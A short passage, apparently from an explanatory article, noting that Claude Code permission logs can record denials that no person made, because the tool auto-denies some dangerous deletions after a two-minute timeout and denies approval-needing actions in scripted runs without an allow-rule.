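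Evaluators would also have to check who or what made each recorded decision. Since September, when Claude Code in its automatic modes asks about certain dangerous deletions, it denies them if nobody answers within two minutes, according to Morph. When developers run Claude Code from a script without choosing a permission mode, it denies any action that would need approval unless something such as an allow-rule permits it, according to Anthropic's documentation. In both cases, the log could contain a denial even though nobody had objected.
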